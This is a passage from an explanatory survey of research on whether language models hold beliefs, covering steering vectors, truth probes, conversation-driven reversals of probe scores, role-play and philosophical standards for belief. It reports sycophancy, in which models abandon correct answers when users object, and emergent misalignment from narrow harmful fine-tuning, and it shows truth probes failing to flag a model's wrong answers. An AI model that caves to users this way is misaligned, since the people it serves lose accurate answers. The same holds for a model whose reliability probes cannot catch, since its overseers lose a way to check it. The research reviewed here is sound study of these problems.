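Vectors made from the probes' weights had no effect on the ratings when the researchers added them at a single layer. Probes detected the change just after that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. Adding the vectors at seven layers together did affect the ratings. Difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer and had smaller side effects, though their largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller.

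The researchers think later layers corrected the intervention. Alternatively, the probe weights may have pointed partly along directions that later layers don't use. Emneby and colleagues found this in the small transformer with the fractal, where steering with the most accurate probe worked poorly.

### Preference and coherence

Steering can make a model favour a concept but also damage its answers. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure these effects separately, as "preference", the model's tendency towards the target concept, and "utility", its ability to give a coherent answer that fits the task. This sense of "utility" is unrelated to the utilities that predict a model's choices.

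They measure both with a pair of opposite answers. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, one answer praises the food and the other criticises it. With probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the two answers, the measures are

$$\text{preference} = \ln\frac{p_+}{p_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln\frac{p_+ + p_-}{1 - p_+ - p_-}$$

Invented numbers show how they can separate:

| Steering | Positive review | Negative review | Preference | Utility |
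|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 0.24 |
| Strong | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

Strong steering gives the highest preference, but the model writes neither review nine times in ten. The paper's example of an incoherent output begins "food food wonderful ???". This measure of competence is approximate for longer answers because it also counts a fluent review in different words as a failure.

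In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, utility was generally highest close to zero strength and fell in both directions. Preference at first rose in proportion to the strength, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues think that strong steering pushes activations out of the region where natural ones lie, and that later layers handle such activations badly. They write preference as

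$$(k\,m + r)\,D(m) + t$$

where $k$, $r$ and $t$ are fitted constants, and $D(m)$ is a factor that is close to 1 for weak steering and falls towards 0 for strong steering. Utility follows a similar formula without the term $k\,m$, because the vector isn't supposed to point towards competence or away from it. When $D(m)$ approaches 0, preference settles at $t$ whatever the strength. This could explain why Llama's answers in the character experiments drifted to fifty-fifty.

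The fitted curves explained more than 95 percent of the variance in most settings. However, the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, including those inside $D(m)$, and Xu and colleagues fitted $D(m)$ to the outputs rather than measuring how far the activations had moved from their natural region. The good fit therefore supports the description of the trade-off more than the explanation.

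Xu and colleagues also trained vectors to favour a concept while keeping both answers probable. On the questions about psychopathy, one of these vectors raised the share of Gemma's answers that were in character from 50 to 99 percent, while a difference-of-means vector raised it only to 53 percent. Trained vectors are better for controlling a model, but they are weaker evidence about what the model represents, because training can settle on any direction that produces the desired output.

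### What a successful intervention shows

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including ones based on differences of means, produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Sometimes this is harmless, because later layers ignore the unnatural part. But they also show, in small networks built for the purpose, that an unnatural activation can switch on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so that the network behaves as the researcher predicted but for a different reason.

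A better test is whether the model uses the changed value in later computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters to read a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the activation at the token for this bit to represent the opposite value, but left the written token as it was. The main model then applied the next move to the changed state 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random changes of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the intervention only favoured one answer.

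Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary steering vectors on two language tasks. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations with correct examples in the prompt and with scrambled ones. Scaled down to that typical length, they had little effect. Copying in the activation from a prompt with correct examples at the same layer alone produced less than 2 percent of the effect of copying the activations at that layer and all later ones.

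They had chosen settings where steering was especially effective, so other vectors may need less exaggeration. The model may also represent the task even though the natural activation failed. Later layers can still attend to the scrambled examples at earlier tokens, and those examples may outweigh a single change at the last token.

A successful steering experiment shows that a vector can change a model's behaviour at the layer and strength tested. It does not show that the model normally uses the vector's direction, or that it uses it as a belief. The evidence that it does is stronger if the change needed is no larger than those that occur without steering, and if it affects more than the output the researcher was targeting. For example, a model with a higher credence in rain should recommend an umbrella, predict wet streets and advise against watering the garden. A vector that only made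 the word "umbrella" more likely would produce only the first of these effects.

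## How context and role change what a direction reads

A probe's weights stay fixed, but the activations it reads depend on everything earlier in the text. Researchers who train a truth probe on isolated statements and then use it within a conversation assume that the activations for true and false statements still differ in the same way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* and found that after some conversations, false answers scored higher than true ones.

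### Scoring both answers to a question

Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to have the opposite answer, so that "Yes" and "No" were correct about equally often. They filtered the results by hand. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

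The researchers ran each question through Gemma twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a logistic probe on 90 percent of the generic questions to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Because they supplied both answers, they could also score answers that Gemma would never give.

They summarised each set of questions with a margin,

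$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before the logistic function, $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the incorrect one. Here is an example with two invented questions and invented scores:

| Question | Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a blocked chakra cause diabetes? | No (correct) | 2.0 | −1.5 |
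| | Yes (incorrect) | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Are chakras absent from anatomy textbooks? | Yes (correct) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| | No (incorrect) | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Before the conversation, the differences are 3 and 2, so the margin is 5. Afterwards they are −2 and −1.5, so the margin is −3.5. Anything that raises the scores of both answers to a question by the same amount cancels out. So does a general tendency to score "Yes" above "No", as long as the questions are balanced. But because the margin is a sum, one large difference can outweigh several small ones, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has reversed.

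### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues started with a short prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and then answers two questions wrongly, claiming, for example, that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Before this prompt, the probe cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers to new questions. The announcement weakened the separation, and after the two examples the incorrect answers scored higher. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Another model, Qwen3 14B, showed the same pattern with more noise.

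The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which answer was factual. Without the opposite-day prompt, the two are always the same, so the training data couldn't distinguish them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the generic questions both with and without the prompt, using the facts as labels each time. The expected answer was now factually wrong in half of the examples, so a signal for it was not much use to the probe.

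### Two conversations

The researchers then applied the new probe during two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither script, but the researchers replayed both as though it had produced the model's side.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but it fell below zero for questions about the topic. Gemma's own answers also changed, and the table shows the percentage that were correct.

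| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The probe therefore gave no warning that Gemma was now answering wrongly. Catching such errors is what people hope a truth probe will do. The chakras conversation is better evidence than the consciousness questions, because the researchers had to count denying experience as the factual answer to those questions, and nobody can look up whether it is correct.

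The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where the probe could first read factuality, and persisted in later layers. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to think that the much stronger models of late 2026 don't have these reversals.

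Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, was even less reliable. With no preceding conversation, 70 of 100 probes trained this way classified at least 90 percent of new generic questions correctly. After a long conversation, many of those 70 did worse than chance even on generic questions.

### Scripts, arguments and stories

In the consciousness conversation, the scores reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the same user messages as when the replies were prewritten. The researchers also replayed a script, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

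The scores changed much less when the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun left them almost unchanged. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares the tested model's name, changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the other conversations did.

The shift was also partly reversible. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions then rose considerably, but not above zero. Oddly, the margin for generic questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly. The probe's scores and the model's answers can evidently change separately to some extent.

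Because these probes read the activation after the answer, they can't show what caused the answer. For a steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Without a conversation, steering along this probe's direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma say "Yes" to chakra questions less often. The effect on the consciousness questions was similar with and without the conversation. So a steering vector can work as intended in one long conversation and do the opposite in another.

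### Sentences that support or contradict a claim

Context should often change a truth score. For example, if a prompt says that a picture shows four children playing in water, the claim that the children are wet should become more probable. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured whether truth probes respond correctly to such information in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

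In one dataset, each prompt poses a school science question, such as when New York has its shortest day. It then labels some relevant premises correct, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and proposes an answer. Other versions label the same premises incorrect. The researchers trained a logistic probe on prompts without premises and applied it to Llama-2-7B. Labelling the premises incorrect instead of correct lowered the average score of right answers from 0.78 to 0.59 and raised that of wrong answers from 0.24 to 0.41, as it should.

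But irrelevant text also changed the scores. Replacing the letters of the premises with random characters changed the scores by about as much as the real premises did. Unrelated premises had about 90 percent of the real premises' effect. Training the probe on prompts that contained premises reduced both figures to between 50 and 60 percent, which is still high for irrelevant text.

Schouten and colleagues distinguish between a model that accepts whatever the prompt asserts about a premise and one that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. If a model relies on its own estimate, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect. The scores of 0.78 and 0.59 show that it does matter, though less than it would if the model simply accepted the prompt's assertions. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more on those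 assertions than the base version did. A chat model that depends on them in this way might well score claims about chakras higher after a conversation full of such claims.

They also moved the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false". The scores of answers the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of answers they contradicted rose. Moving one sentence along the truth direction therefore changed another sentence's position on it. This suggests that the model uses the direction, or something close to it, when it draws inferences.

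### Why text might produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text without being told which sentences are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth directions arise because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

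In their simplest experiment, each training sequence states two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. Either both are correct or both are random. Suppose 80 percent of the sequences are correct. A model that ignores the first fact can do no better than give the correct second fact a probability of about 0.8 every time. A model that checks the first fact can be almost certain of the second if the first was right, and spread its probability evenly if it was wrong. When there are many possible facts, checking saves an average of

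$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$$

bits per prediction.

Small transformers trained on such sequences memorised the facts before a linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones. In one setting, memorisation happened within about 1,000 batches of training data, and the probe worked only after about 7,500. In the simplest version of the network, attention adds the fact that the model has memorised and subtracts the fact stated in the text. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. The rescaling step that follows turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect, and also makes the next prediction more confident.

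The evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles with labels for whether each event happened, 2.1 percent of the events were labelled certainly false. The probability that two events from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if the labels were independent. However, an event is labelled false if the article says it didn't happen, so an accurate report that a bomb failed to explode would contribute a "false" event. The figure therefore doesn't show that false assertions cluster.

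Llama-3-8B behaves as the proposal predicts. It assigned about 4.6 times as much probability to the correct ending of a factual sentence after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding a difference-of-means truth vector tended to raise this probability, even after false sentences.

If truth directions arise this way, they exist because they help to predict what the writer will say next. They would combine the model's memory of the facts with a belief about the source of the text. But the proposal doesn't fully explain the chakras conversation. A single signal for "this text is unreliable" should have affected the generic questions too, but Gemma answered 95 percent of those about general facts correctly. The model would need something more specific, such as an expectation that this speaker is wrong about chakras and right about physics.

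### The beliefs of characters

If a text contains several points of view, a probe could be reading any of them. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character may or may not notice a change. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. They trained one probe to predict whether Noor believes a statement about the pitcher, and another to predict whether the statement is true for an observer who knows everything in the story. When Noor misses the swap, the correct labels for the two probes are opposite.

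They read the activations of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The observer's view could be predicted accurately from many heads. For the character's belief, predictions from most heads were no better than chance, but those from a group in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate. Steering towards "the character believes this, but it is false" raised the model's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered it from 95 to 85 percent for characters who had seen the change. Steering only towards "the character believes this" had almost no effect.

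Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief, but it could be something simpler. The pitcher ends up containing almond milk whether or not Noor sees the swap, so a probe could succeed by detecting which milk the story mentions last. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on 12 models and reached 95 percent accuracy for the observer's view even with a model of 70 million parameters. A model that small is unlikely to understand the stories, which makes a simple cue like this more plausible.

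The characters' beliefs were harder to read. The best probes reached about 80 percent accuracy in Llama-2-13B and about 60 percent in the similarly sized Pythia-12B. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the original probes weren't just fitting noise. But small changes to the prompt affected their accuracy. It fell when Bortoletto and colleagues put ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from another story. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although they had expected this to help. It rose when they explicitly stated the character's initial belief in the story. The probe for the observer's view lost little accuracy, remaining at about 95 percent even with a misleading statement.

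Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates these points of view. They gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. In three model families, they found a small set of directions that controlled the colour in the answer. Directions fitted to answers about Anna's belief worked nearly as well on answers about reality, so they represented the colour without indicating whether it was the believed or the real one.

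A separate set of directions, at the end of the question, determined whether the model gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be or its real colour. The researchers copied in the activation along these directions from a sentence about somebody's belief about another object. The model then switched every time from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it to be, and never gave the other object's colour. Removing the component along these directions in OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero.

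A linear probe on the colour word alone could also separate belief from reality, although the directions that controlled the colour did not distinguish the two. A researcher who probed only the colour word would therefore find this information somewhere other than where the model uses it. Steele and colleagues use "reality" to mean what the prompt presents as real, not what the model learned about the world in training.

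### Whether a role-playing model believes its lines

Besides describing a character such as Anna, a model can speak as one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a historical figure represents that figure's mistaken beliefs as true. They used two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist.

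For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves," and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If a role changes what the model represents as true, it should raise the scores of the statements the character would have believed but not the scores of the others.

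They induced the characters in four ways. They described the character in the prompt, gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the character, or trained it on 300 answers in character. The fourth and most intensive method, open character training, trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

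The truth probes were logistic, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. For models with changed weights, the researchers trained a new probe on the changed model. They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

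| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers gave the right identity for its characters 98 percent of the time. When challenged, it usually abandoned the characters' false beliefs, often while remaining in character, but it defended 65 percent of the true claims they would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's answers much more than what it represents as true, while emergent misalignment changes both.

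The comparison with emergent misalignment is inexact, because its rise of 0.28 concerns false claims about historical atrocities and its behavioural results cover 13 kinds of statement. Ordinary role-play also changed the scores. With every method, scores for the characters' false beliefs rose relative to those for falsehoods the characters would have rejected. But in Llama, biographical facts about other characters produced an effect about three quarters as large, so much of the change may come from a general historical setting.

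The paper names several confounds. The probes may track coherence or likelihood, and a superseded scientific theory is a more plausible falsehood than the ones in the training data. The researchers also trained the probes on plain text but used them on chat-formatted text. The probe still worked at layer 56 of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.92, but was at chance at layers 24 to 30. The 0.12 for open character training comes from layer 30, but the corresponding figure at layer 56 was 0.20, so that conclusion doesn't depend on layer 30.

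Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate what the characters would have believed from what they would have rejected. Its direction was at right angles to the truth direction, which they take as evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply detect what a character would say. This result shows that the truth direction isn't a general detector of old-fashioned opinions, but it could still track the views of whichever character the model is currently playing.

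### Three explanations of a reversal

If the false answer to a chakra question scores higher along the direction than the true one after the chakras conversation, the model's beliefs may have changed, the direction may now represent something else, or the direction may always have tracked what is right to say in the current role.

A change of mind should respond to evidence, outlast a change of speaker and affect the model's reasoning elsewhere. The weak effect of stories fits this, because a story isn't evidence for what happens in it, and Schouten and colleagues found that relevant premises do change the scores. The scripted argument doesn't fit, because the scores swung with the speaker while both sides' arguments remained in the conversation. In the chakras conversation, an exchange of self-criticism undid much of the shift. Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for a change of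 mind, since the false claims scored higher, survived challenges and affected the model's reasoning, but it required changing the model's weights.

If the direction's meaning changed instead, Gemma would still distinguish true from false claims about chakras, but along a different direction. The steering result fits this explanation, though it used another direction at another token. Truth directions can move. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, adding a question and an answer cue to the prompt rotated one by almost 90 degrees. Emergent misalignment reduced the cosine between Llama's old and new truth directions to about 0.58. But a general rotation would also have disrupted the generic questions, so the change would have to be limited to the conversation's topic.

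Researchers could test this by training a new probe on some of the chakra questions inside the conversation and checking it on the rest. If the best new probe were the old one with its sign reversed, the result would fit all three explanations. A different direction that gave the right answers both before and after the conversation would show that Gemma still represented the facts.

If the direction tracks what is right to say in the current role, its scores should follow the speaker, reverse quickly, change with the model's answers, and not depend on who wrote the script. Apart from the mismatch after the self-criticism, this is what Lampinen and colleagues found, and they favour an explanation based on role-play. The preference vector behaved similarly when a prompt told Gemma it was a compulsive liar.

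The retrained probe is a problem for the simplest version of this idea, because it learned to score the true answer higher even on opposite day, when the right thing to say is false. But someone playing opposite day still knows that the Sun is larger than the Earth, whereas someone who preaches about chakras believes in them. The retrained direction may therefore track what the current character believes, not what the character is supposed to say.

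Sturgeon and colleagues' results count against this version too, because it implies that Darwin's false beliefs would score as true when Llama played Darwin, and they mostly didn't. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, but that doesn't seem to matter, since they report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn. But the two experiments also used different models, and the chakras script contained claims about chakras in the model's own voice, while the Darwin prompt only described a character.

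Some changes of answer barely involve the truth direction. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning them when the user objected. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction greatly reduced these reversals. The two directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22. A model can apparently give in to a user without the process that moves its scores in the chakras conversation. To find out what moves those scores, researchers could use the same probe on one model given a Darwin prompt and, separately, a replayed script in which Darwin defends the aether.

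## What a representation must do to count as a belief

After the chakras conversation, false answers scored higher than true ones along a direction that researchers had trained to track truth. This shift was a change in Gemma's beliefs only if positions along that direction were beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They want to know whether the representation functions as a belief inside the model, and whether treating it as one helps people understand and predict the model. If nothing in a model meets the standards, they see little point in saying that the model has beliefs.

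Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because developers train them only to predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth, at least about some things, helped them reproduce.

### Accuracy

A representation meets the accuracy standard if a probe that reads it is mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs. For yes-or-no beliefs, researchers can count correct classifications. For credences, they can use a scoring rule such as the Brier score. They can also check that the probe assigns a credence of about 0.5 to claims that nobody could know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way".

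The standard exists because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed at so many tasks. If a representation were often wrong and this didn't affect the model's performance, something else would have to explain the success. Philosophers make a similar assumption about people, which they call the principle of charity. To interpret a stranger whose language you don't know, you have to assume that they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, though not necessarily about harder subjects, such as monetary policy.

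Accuracy is an easier standard to test than reasonableness, because nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the internet. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might seem fairer, since someone who controlled all of a model's training text could fill it with falsehoods that the model would be reasonable to believe.

Like the labels for a truth probe, accuracy can't distinguish truth from a property that nearly always coincides with it, such as acceptance by scientists.

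### Coherence

A coherent representation gives consistent scores to related statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. The representation should also be rich, meaning that it scores combinations of statements too. If "Paris is in France" has a credence of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" has 0.8, the credence that both are true must lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

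Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Riga is in Latvia" and 0.5 to "Riga is not in Latvia". These scores add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Someone with these credences would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Riga is in Latvia, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 30 cents either way. The scores are also less accurate than they need to be. The table shows the total squared error of the two scores, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

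| Scores | Riga is in Latvia | Riga is not in Latvia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

Lowering both scores by 0.15 makes them coherent and reduces the error wherever Riga is. More generally, Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a smaller squared error in every possible case. A model that benefits from accurate credences would therefore also benefit from coherent ones.

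Incoherent scores can also come from the probe. Suppose the model represents the two statements coherently, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, or log-odds of 0.69 and −0.69. If the probe's constant is too high by 0.69, its outputs will be log-odds of 1.39 and 0, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Researchers need to calibrate a probe before attributing incoherence to the model.

Testing a model's coherence, unlike testing its accuracy, doesn't require knowing the right answers. For example, its credences that the number of stars is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, whatever the number is. Coherence also seems to predict how robust a model's answers are. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that a model can answer a question the same way every time and still change its answer after mild interference from the context. Answers that were consistent with the model's answers about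 related facts were more resistant to such interference.

A work of fiction can be coherent. A representation of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could satisfy every rule of probability, even though Holmes never lived at 221B Baker Street. Contrast-consistent search relies on coherence alone, so it can't distinguish such a representation from one of what is true in the real world.

### Uniformity

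Uniformity requires the same representation, read by the same method, in every domain. If "true" were at one end of a direction for statements about cities and at the other end for statements about numbers, the representation would fail this requirement, even if a separate probe for each domain could read it perfectly.

The reason to require uniformity is mainly practical. Researchers can label statements about cities, but they can't label most contested claims in economics or predictions about who would do a job well. A probe trained on cities can help with these only if the model represents their truth in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single belief-like representation. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. For example, the truth of "A and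 B" may become readable at a later layer than the truth of "A", but a theory that predicted the right layer for each would let researchers read both with one method.

The usual test for a general truth direction is to train a probe on some domains and try it on others. A failure is hard to interpret because, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a general direction may exist even if the training data don't lead the probe to it. The probe trained only on affirmative sentences, described earlier, failed for this reason. Successful transfer doesn't rule out domain-specific directions, because a model can have both kinds.

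A uniform representation may also need more than one direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that affect truth-related behaviour in several families of models. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions, with no negative weights. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone also contains (1, 1) and (3, 1). A method that read the whole cone the same way in every domain would still meet the uniformity standard.

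A representation could be uniform across topics and still have little to do with truth. For example, a model could represent how familiar a sentence sounds along the same direction, whether the sentence is about cities, medicines or numbers.

### Use

The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation when it determines its output, as an agent relies on a belief when deciding how to act. A representation that recorded the truth but had no effect on the output would not explain the model's behaviour.

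Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. The simplest tests involve grammar. For example, changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make the model continue with "is" instead of "are". The effects of a belief also depend on what the model is trying to do, so a convincing test has to cover many tasks. A model that tries to inform people and one that tries to deceive them both do better with true beliefs, but they give opposite answers.

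*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tests whether models use a candidate belief representation in cases where belief and truth differ. Models tended to stand by answers that a probe classified as "correct" and to retract those it classified as "incorrect", even when the probe was wrong. Steering towards "correct" suppressed retractions, while steering towards "incorrect" made them much more common. Steering towards "incorrect" also made models more likely to continue past the answer and produce facts that could help check it, such as a person's birthplace. Producing these facts is more like an effect of doubt than of a simple push towards the words of a retraction.

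David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit did well on use, since the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did badly on coherence, since the model did not continue the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

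Other states besides beliefs guide behaviour. A goal does, and so does a tendency to answer "True".

### Combining the standards

Each standard excludes some representations that aren't beliefs but pass another standard. The Sherlock Holmes representation is inaccurate about the real world. Familiarity is incoherent, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes how familiar it is. A goal fails the accuracy standard, since people often want things that aren't yet the case. Scientific acceptance is harder to exclude because it is accurate, nearly coherent on settled questions, and applicable to many domains, and a model could rely on it when answering. To separate it from belief, researchers would need cases where the model has good evidence against what scientists accept.

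All four standards come in degrees. Even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein think a representation becomes more belief-like as it does better on each standard. However, they give no thresholds or weights, so the standards don't determine whether a direction with 95 percent accuracy and a weak effect on behaviour is more belief-like than one with 80 percent accuracy and a strong effect.

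The four standards also leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time. A person's beliefs mostly persist from day to day and change in response to evidence, but philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about what standards they should meet at a single moment. This omission matters for language models because a direction could meet all four standards on isolated statements and still reverse during a conversation.

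In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models like those behind current chatbots against all four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on individual attention heads.

| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, tests across datasets | Moderate |
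| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. This makes some sense, because a head's output comes from one component, while the residual stream mixes the outputs of all earlier components. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

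The uniformity result fits the idea that a general truth direction exists but a probe trained on narrow data can miss it. Varied data also give a probe more domains to fit, so its accuracy on domains left out of training is more informative. The moderate coherence is the main weakness. Many properties correlate with truth, and many directions change behaviour when researchers steer along them, but far fewer keep the right relations between a statement, its negation and its paraphrases.

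### Inner states or predictable behaviour

Whether a model that met all four standards would have beliefs depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that believing something requires an inner state with the right content and causal role. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite three conditions on such states from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The states must be capable of being true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must also have causal powers and largely follow the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want.

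Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of a rational agent that has them. On Dennett's version, a system is a believer if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, whatever its inner structure. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of such views.

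Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both theories to agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their replies in its plans. An interpretationist would say that the agent wanted to hold a party, because without that goal its many conversations have little in common. A representationalist can reach the same conclusion by looking at how the agent worked internally. Each agent had a file of English sentences about its observations and goals, and a program passed the important ones to a language model that planned the agent's day. These sentences had content and affected what the agent did.

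A representationalist, though, would say these beliefs were in a text file. If the file wrongly recorded that a neighbour was coming to the party, the agent would plan for the neighbour. A truth probe on the underlying model might measure the plausibility the model assigned to the sentence, but the agent's belief would be the sentence in the file. Some beliefs of an agent that keeps notes may therefore be in its notes rather than in activation space.

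Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider language models without such files. They argue that the models' inner states meet five conditions from theories of representation: they carry information about the world, affect the output, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, in this case training. The belief triangles in small transformers are a clear example of shared structure. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these dispositions, which comes mostly from games, suggestive but inconclusive.

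Interpretationism seems to allow too many believers. One can predict a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is warm and wants to report this. Dennett replies that such a description counts only if it explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, and for a thermometer it doesn't.

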